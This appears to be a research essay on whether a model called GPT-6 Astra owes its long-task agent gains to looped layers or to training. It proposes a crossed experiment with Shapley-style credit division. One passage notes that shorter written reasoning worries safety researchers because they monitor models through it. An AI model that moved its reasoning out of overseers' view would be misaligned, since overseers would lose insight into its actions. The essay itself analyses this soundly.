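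*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks, with 37 groups ranging from arithmetic to crosswords. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) Like METR, it relates a model's success on tasks to the time people need to do them. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the post's best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

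The exact figure depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Fitting a curve to the short-answer tasks gave two and a half hours, but Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the existing tasks could not show where its ability ends. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. That cut the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed at some tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. The 80% horizon is less sensitive to the imaginary tasks, at one minute without them and a minute and a half with them, although its interval is also wide.

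The scores on individual tasks don't depend on that assumption:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Writing shell commands, first set | 77% | 85% |
| Writing shell commands, second set | 88% | 87% |

Many of the largest gains came on tasks that need several reasoning steps in a row, as expected from a model with more usable depth. Sudoku also needs such steps but improved much less. Shell commands, the closest thing here to an agent's individual actions, hardly changed. They had less room to improve, but the pattern is still a reason not to assume that hidden calculation carries over to agent work.

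The same post reports that Astra scored about 12 percentage points higher on competition mathematics when the prompt ended with meaningless filler, a count from 1 to 500. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute. An ordinary transformer can use these for parallel calculations, so the gain does not show that Astra passes a long hidden calculation from token to token. A similar gain on a task that must be done in sequence would be better evidence, but the chain-of-lookups task could not show one because Astra already scored 100% on it.

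### Fewer steps or fewer mistakes

Another clue is that Astra can solve problems with fewer written reasoning steps, according to OpenAI. In simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. If loops do some of the computation internally, the model has less to write. Safety researchers worry about having less written reasoning because they rely on it to monitor what models are doing.

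Sebastian Raschka's rival explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors and backtrack less. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and every mistake takes five extra steps to undo and repair. A model that errs on 20% of steps writes about 200 steps in total, and one that errs on 5% writes about 125. The second model's reasoning is more than a third shorter, though it does no more of the work internally.

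Raschka's account explains both the shorter reasoning and the greater success on long tasks. A model that makes fewer mistakes will write less and finish more long tasks, whatever caused the improvement. If looping only moved steps from the text into the network, it would shorten the reasoning but not necessarily make the answers more reliable.

However, fewer written mistakes can't explain Astra's results on LatentMathBench, because the model writes no steps there. Astra must be doing more in each forward pass, through some combination of depth, size and training. Both accounts are probably partly right, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to say how much each contributes. The technology site Sify reports that Raschka has also warned against assuming that looping is what hides Astra's reasoning.

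### From hidden calculation to long agent tasks

Astra also does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests of agent work. All figures in the table come from OpenAI, which reports each model's best score across all effort levels. Fable 5 and 5.1 are Anthropic models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 21.4% | 52.6% |
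| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| Database migration (OpenAI's own test) | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 67.4% |

On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored nearly three times as high as its predecessor, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5. The version number suggests that Fable 5.1 is a minor update, so its gain probably came from more training rather than a new architecture. Anthropic hasn't said what changed, though, and developers can give a model with a new architecture any version number. If the gain did come from training, then training can produce a jump almost as large as the one people attribute to Astra's loops.

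The gains are also very uneven. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. Raschka likewise observes that on an independent index of coding agents, Astra is at the frontier without being far ahead. If a lack of serial depth had been the main thing holding back long software tasks, removing it should have helped here too. (Several models score between 72% and 74% on DeepSWE, so the test may have a ceiling that hides some of the difference.)

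Other changes in Astra are easier to connect with long tasks than its layers are. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes mistook a mid-task instruction for a new goal and lost the original request, and that Astra does this less. Astra also scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent with a long history needs both abilities. OpenAI also trained Astra specifically for professional software and gave it a new way to keep notes. Even on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, Astra got its near-perfect score using a harness in which OpenAI had changed two settings.

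The evidence from these two models doesn't connect architecture to success on long agent tasks. Descriptions of Mythos's architecture are guesses. The reports that Astra uses looping are credible, and its ability to calculate without writing is exceptional, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested whether its agents rely on that ability. Because an agent writes as it works, it may seldom need to follow more than a few updates internally. Astra's loops could still be making each command a little more reliable, which would matter a great deal over hundreds of steps, but the published scores can't distinguish that effect from the effect of training.

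## A study design that would separate the explanations

OpenAI released Astra's reported loops and its new training together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much either would have achieved alone. A study could find out by training at least four models: an ordinary one and a looped one trained only on short tasks, and one of each trained on both short and long tasks. Further tests on these models could show whether the gains came through planning, state tracking or more reliable steps.

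### Four models from one starting point

The four models should differ only in their layers and in the length of their training tasks. One practical way to build them is this:

1. Train one ordinary model on most of its text.
2. Make two copies and train both on the rest of the text, in the same order. One copy now repeats its middle layers.
3. Copy each of these again. Give one copy reinforcement learning on tasks of up to ten steps and the other on tasks of up to several hundred, in the same subjects and with the same amount of computation.
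4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different random seeds, because two training runs with the same settings can produce models of different quality.

NVIDIA has already shown that a model can start looping partway through training. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 4 billion parameters and 72 layers, of which the middle 40 can run up to four times. The model trained without loops on its first 4.5 trillion tokens and with them on the next 1.5 trillion. An otherwise identical model without loops could share the first three quarters of that training. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) uses less compute by converting an existing 1-billion-parameter model into a looped one with some further training. The comparison model would need the same further training, or the looped model might do better just because it had seen more text.

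The training text has to be identical because it can affect results more than the architecture does. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites 8-billion-parameter models that were trained on equal amounts of text from three data sets and averaged between 53.2 and 60.1 on the same tests. That gap was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studies. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that people easily credit gains from data to something else, and notes that Qwen3 has almost the same design as the much weaker Llama 2.

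No ordinary model with the same pretraining as Ouro, a looped model, is publicly available, so *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) had to compare Ouro with Qwen3 and Llama models.

*LoopCoder-v2* comes closest to the architecture half of the study. It compares 7-billion-parameter coding models with one to four loops, all trained on the same 18 trillion tokens and fine-tuned the same way. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

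| Loops | HumanEval+ (short functions) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1 | 43.0 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 27.6 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 22.4 | 9.0 |

A second loop added 3 points on short functions and 21 on software repair, as the architecture explanation predicts. With a third loop, both scores fell below those of the one-loop model. To save time, this design runs its loops in parallel, so each token receives the previous token's state instead of its own, and the researchers attribute the decline to this mismatch. If they had tested only the three-loop version, they might have concluded that looping makes agents worse. The study should therefore include several looped designs.

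Reinforcement learning could turn a small initial advantage from looping into a large one, because agents produce their own training attempts and GRPO needs at least one success on a task to learn from it. With eight attempts per task, a model with a 5% success rate succeeds at least once on 34% of tasks, compared with 8% for a model with a 1% success rate. To measure this effect, the researchers could train an extra pair of models on the same fixed set of attempts, recorded from a different model.

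### Why the budgets can't all match

Suppose a looped model has *a* parameters outside the repeated block and *b* inside it, and runs the block *r* times. It stores *a* + *b* parameters, but its computation per token is that of an ordinary model with *a* + *rb*. An ordinary model with *N* parameters could match both only if

*a* + *b* = *N* = *a* + *rb*

which means (*r* − 1)*b* = 0. Either the block runs once or there is nothing in it, so the model isn't looped at all.

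Take a looped model with 0.4 billion parameters outside the block, 0.6 billion inside and four loops. It stores 1 billion parameters and computes like a model with 2.8 billion. The study could compare it with three ordinary models:

| Ordinary model | Training text | Training computation | Computation per token in use | What it would mean if the looped model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Same | 36% | 36% | Looping helps, perhaps only by adding computation |
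| 2.8 billion parameters | Same | Same | Same | Repeating layers works better than adding separate ones |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.8 times as much | Same | 36% | Looping is a better use of training computation than more text |

Including all three for both kinds of training raises the number of models from four to eight.

Schwethelm and colleagues matched computation per token, as in the second comparison. They found no consistent differences beyond the variation between runs on mathematics word problems or small reasoning puzzles. A small study could therefore find no difference in the abilities it was designed to test.

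They also found that the training method changes how much each loop helps. To save computation, developers often train only the last few loops directly. In their tests, this lowered the exponent for the value of a loop from about 0.46 to 0.38. The models still predicted text better, because the saved computation let developers train them on more text. A different way of passing information between loops raised the exponent to 0.65. So a poor result for one looped model may reflect how its developers trained it.

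### Success plotted against computation

Two models that use the same amount of computation per token can still use different amounts per task, because one may need fewer steps. Fishman and colleagues ran the same Dory model with one loop and with four. The last column below shows the number of output tokens multiplied by the number of layers applied per token (72 with one loop and 192 with four).

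| Test | Score, 1 loop → 4 loops | Output tokens per attempt | Computation with 4 loops, relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 815 → 967 Elo | 212,000 → 85,000 | 1.07 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.5% → 22.2% | 109,000 → 54,000 | 1.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.3% → 61.8% | 33,600 → 24,800 | 1.97 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.6% → 14.7% | 23,000 → 17,600 | 2.04 |

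Four loops need 2.7 times as much computation per token. But on office work the model finished in 49 turns instead of 116, so the total barely rose. (The estimate covers only the tokens the model wrote. It also has to process files and tool results.)

None of the earlier open looped models was an agent trained with reinforcement learning, a gap that Dory partly fills. The NVIDIA team ran separate copies of the model, each with a fixed number of loops, to avoid the software problem that Ouro's developers had encountered.

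Testing at a single token budget could still mislead, since one model might lead at a million tokens and another at ten million. Researchers should plot each model's success rate against total computation, with a separate curve for each task length. If the looped and ordinary models' curves coincide, looping is just another way to use computation. If the looped model's curve levels off at a higher success rate, it finishes tasks that the ordinary model doesn't at any budget tested. If an agent isn't told its token limit, researchers can run it once with the largest budget and check what it had finished at each smaller one.

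Researchers should repeat the experiments in at least three harnesses, because the harness can change which model performs best. One could be a plain loop, another could add notes and summaries, and the third could be tuned separately for each model with equal effort.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose the study gives these time horizons, which are invented:

| | Short-task training | Long-task training |
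|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Looped layers | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |

The total gain is from 1 hour to 12, or log₂ 12 = 3.58 doublings. As with the DeepSeek models and their harnesses, the shares depend on which change comes first. For architecture they are:

- **Architecture first.** The horizon rises from 1 hour to 1.5, a gain of 0.58 doublings, or 16% of the total.
- **Training first.** Architecture then raises the horizon from 4 hours to 12, a gain of 1.58 doublings, or 44%.

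The Shapley value averages a change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be added. Here architecture's value is (0.58 + 1.58) / 2 = 1.08 doublings, or 30% of the gain, and training accounts for the other 70%.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four conditions that only this average meets. A factor that never changes the result gets no credit, and factors with identical effects get equal credit. The credits add up to the total. If researchers add the results of two tests, each factor's credit for the combined result is the sum of its credits for the two tests. These rules make the division consistent and fair, but the 30% share isn't the effect of any change a developer could make. Adding loops, for example, multiplies the horizon by 1.5 without the new training and by 3 with it.

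If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 1.5 × 4 = 6 hours. The actual horizon is 12 hours, so the interaction between them adds one more doubling. The Shapley value splits that doubling equally between the two factors. It is more informative to report that architecture alone adds 0.58 doublings, training alone adds 2, and their interaction adds 1 more.

The shares also depend on the scale. If they are calculated in hours instead of doublings, architecture's share is 5% when it comes first, 73% when it comes second and 39% on average. With five changes instead of two, there are 120 orders to average over.

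### Published attempts to divide the credit

Researchers have used these methods to study AI progress before, though apparently never to separate looping from long-task training. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to explain why image classifiers improved. They credited better algorithms with 70.6% of the gain between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, and more computation with 29.3%. *Who's responsible?* (2019) proposed dividing credit between a learning algorithm and individual training examples.

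Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, to its training computation, release period and developer. Computation explained about a third of the variation in their scores across all the models, but 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

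Mertens and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any to test the causes. Their analysis can't separate a better architecture from better data, because both show up as greater efficiency for a developer, period or model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing the assumptions can move some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

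In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead used ablations to measure how much computation each of several improvements saved in small language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older recurrent design, but combining the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The interaction was negative, the opposite of the one in the invented example.

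The measured efficiency gain of transformers over LSTMs also grew with scale, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. The gain from an architecture in a small study may therefore be quite different from its gain at the frontier. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one series of modern models gets 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but makes no progress compared with ordinary transformers.

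The closest published match to a crossed study is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one model recipe and one data set from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained all 49 combinations. At their largest budget, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as multiplying computation by 12.0, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. They conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

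That percentage can hide a large interaction. By the same measure, the invented example is 97% additive, even though its interaction amounts to a doubling. Patel and Han's figures also suggest an interaction. Over six years, independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but their figure for both changes together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the recipe accounts for 48% of that gain if it is added first and 8% if it is added second, with a Shapley average of 28%. Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination in the grid, so some of the irregularity is noise.

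Neither study included reinforcement learning or long tasks, but Fishman and colleagues provide a small hint about both. They tested a training method that tends to send harder tasks to copies of the model with more loops. It improved scores on all six tests with both one loop and four, but the largest gains were on agent tasks with four loops, including a rise from 14.0% to 21.4% on Terminal-Bench. The benefit of this training therefore depended on the number of loops, but the method was designed for looped models, so long-task training in general may not have the same effect.

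Credit can also shift during training. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tracked a small model as it learned arithmetic with two to five operations. On five-operation problems, training examples with three or four operations gave most of their benefit early on, and examples with five became dominant later. Some interactions changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse. The proposed study should therefore divide credit separately for each task length and at more than one point in training.

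### Tests on the finished models

The crossed design measures how much looping and training add, but not how they help. To investigate how they help, researchers can run further tests on all the models and check whether the better model's lead changes.

| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the plan | Planning, if the lead shrinks most here | Planning, if the lead stays | A good plan can reveal part of the state |
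| Supply the state | State tracking, if the lead shrinks most here | State tracking, if the lead stays | The model may ignore the record |
| Supply both | More reliable steps, if a lead remains | More reliable steps, if the lead disappears | Long prompts may distract one model more |
| Give single steps alone | The plain account, if step accuracy predicts the long-task gain | The plain account, if the real gain is much larger | Isolated steps may be easier |
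| Switch off written reasoning | Architecture, if the looped model keeps its lead | Architecture, if the lead disappears | Models may have no practice at working silently |
| Reduce the loops | Architecture, if long tasks suffer far more than short ones | Architecture, if long tasks barely change | The model may be unused to fewer loops |
| Coarsen the hidden state | Architecture, if long tasks fail first | Detailed hidden calculation, if long tasks survive | Coarsening may damage everything the model does |
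| Plant an error | State tracking, if the better model corrects its record more often | State tracking, if both recover equally often | Edited text may look unfamiliar to the model |

The plan and state tests would follow Rakhsha and colleagues. Combining them with the crossed design could also show that two explanations are both right. For example, if the looped model's lead disappears when both models receive the correct state, looping probably helped by improving state tracking.

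Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect recurrence to make written reasoning less necessary, so switching it off should hurt a looped model less than one without loops. But in *LoopCoder-v2*, adding written reasoning raised the two-loop model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 35.4% to 62.3%, and its researchers say it did not help the version without loops. If so, switching off written reasoning would shrink the looped model's lead, even though that lead depends on the loops.

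Training also affects the result. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) trained a looped model's hidden states to match correct written reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, the model did as well on mathematics as one that wrote out its reasoning, whereas earlier methods that skipped the writing had done worse. For a fair test, researchers should train both the looped and the ordinary model to work without writing out their reasoning before comparing them.

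Reducing Dory from four loops to one lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 72% to 69%, but nearly halved its success rate on Terminal-Bench. This looks like the pattern the architecture explanation predicts, but compounding errors could also produce it. By the compounding formula, an error rate about 40% higher per step would explain the drops on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. Researchers could check this by measuring Dory's accuracy on single agent steps with one loop and with four.

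Lack of practice with one loop is a weaker objection for Dory than for most looped models, because four in seven of its reinforcement-learning tasks ran that way. But the harder tasks tended to go to copies with more loops, so Dory practised difficult work mainly with more than one loop.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536. Researchers could make the hidden state coarser by replacing the state passed between loops with the nearest entry in a fixed list, then shortening the list step by step. An entry from a list of 128 can carry 7 bits, enough to record any of the 120 arrangements of five cups.

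If the model can still complete long tasks with very few bits per token, the loops don't need to pass on much detail. If it fails at long tasks but still completes short ones, the detail matters. The researchers should first train the model with the coarser state, because any sudden change to its internal numbers could make it fail.

Researchers could plant an error in one entry of an agent's notes and count how many steps the agent takes to correct it. Half of these runs should contain an obvious clue to the error, such as a failed command, because noticing a clue and checking without one are different skills. As a control, other runs would get a correct edit of the same length. The planted errors should come from the agent's own earlier failures so that they look natural.

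### Sample size and cost

Interactions take more runs to measure than simple gains. Researchers need about 400 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success rate between two models near 50%, and about 800 per model to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction among four models. Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent, so the study needs many different tasks as well as repeats.

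The study would need to measure time horizons with similar precision. A standard error of about 13% for each horizon would give it the same 80% chance of detecting the one-doubling interaction in the invented example. The published interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an error about five times as large on a logarithmic scale. Giving all the models the same tasks would help, because errors in the task lengths would partly cancel out.

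Extra test runs can't make up for having too few trained models. If each design has only one model, a lucky training run can look like a better architecture. Three seeds for each of the eight models would mean 24 final training runs, although many could share their early training.

*LoopCoder-v2* reports that training took one million GPU hours in total. That seems low, because by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its four models would need about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or over two million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at its full rated speed. Converting existing 1-billion-parameter models would take far less compute. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that measuring the value of a loop in a new design takes about 20 small runs and 5 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, but the models in those runs are too small to do long agent tasks.

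### Who could run which part

Anyone with access to a model's public interface can supply a plan or a correct state, test single steps, change the harness and limit the number of tokens. They can also plant errors in notes and tool results if their harness controls that text. They can switch off written reasoning only if the developer allows it, and they often can't confirm that hidden reasoning has stopped too.

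Changing the loops or the hidden state requires access to the model's weights. Dory's are public, so university researchers could run those tests now. They could also train the crossed models at around 1 billion parameters, though models that small might succeed on long tasks too rarely to compare.

Only a developer can run the full study at the frontier. The effect of an architecture can change with scale, so the developer should train the crossed models at two or three sizes and check whether the interaction grows. It could then publish the four time horizons and their uncertainty for each size without revealing how the layers are arranged.
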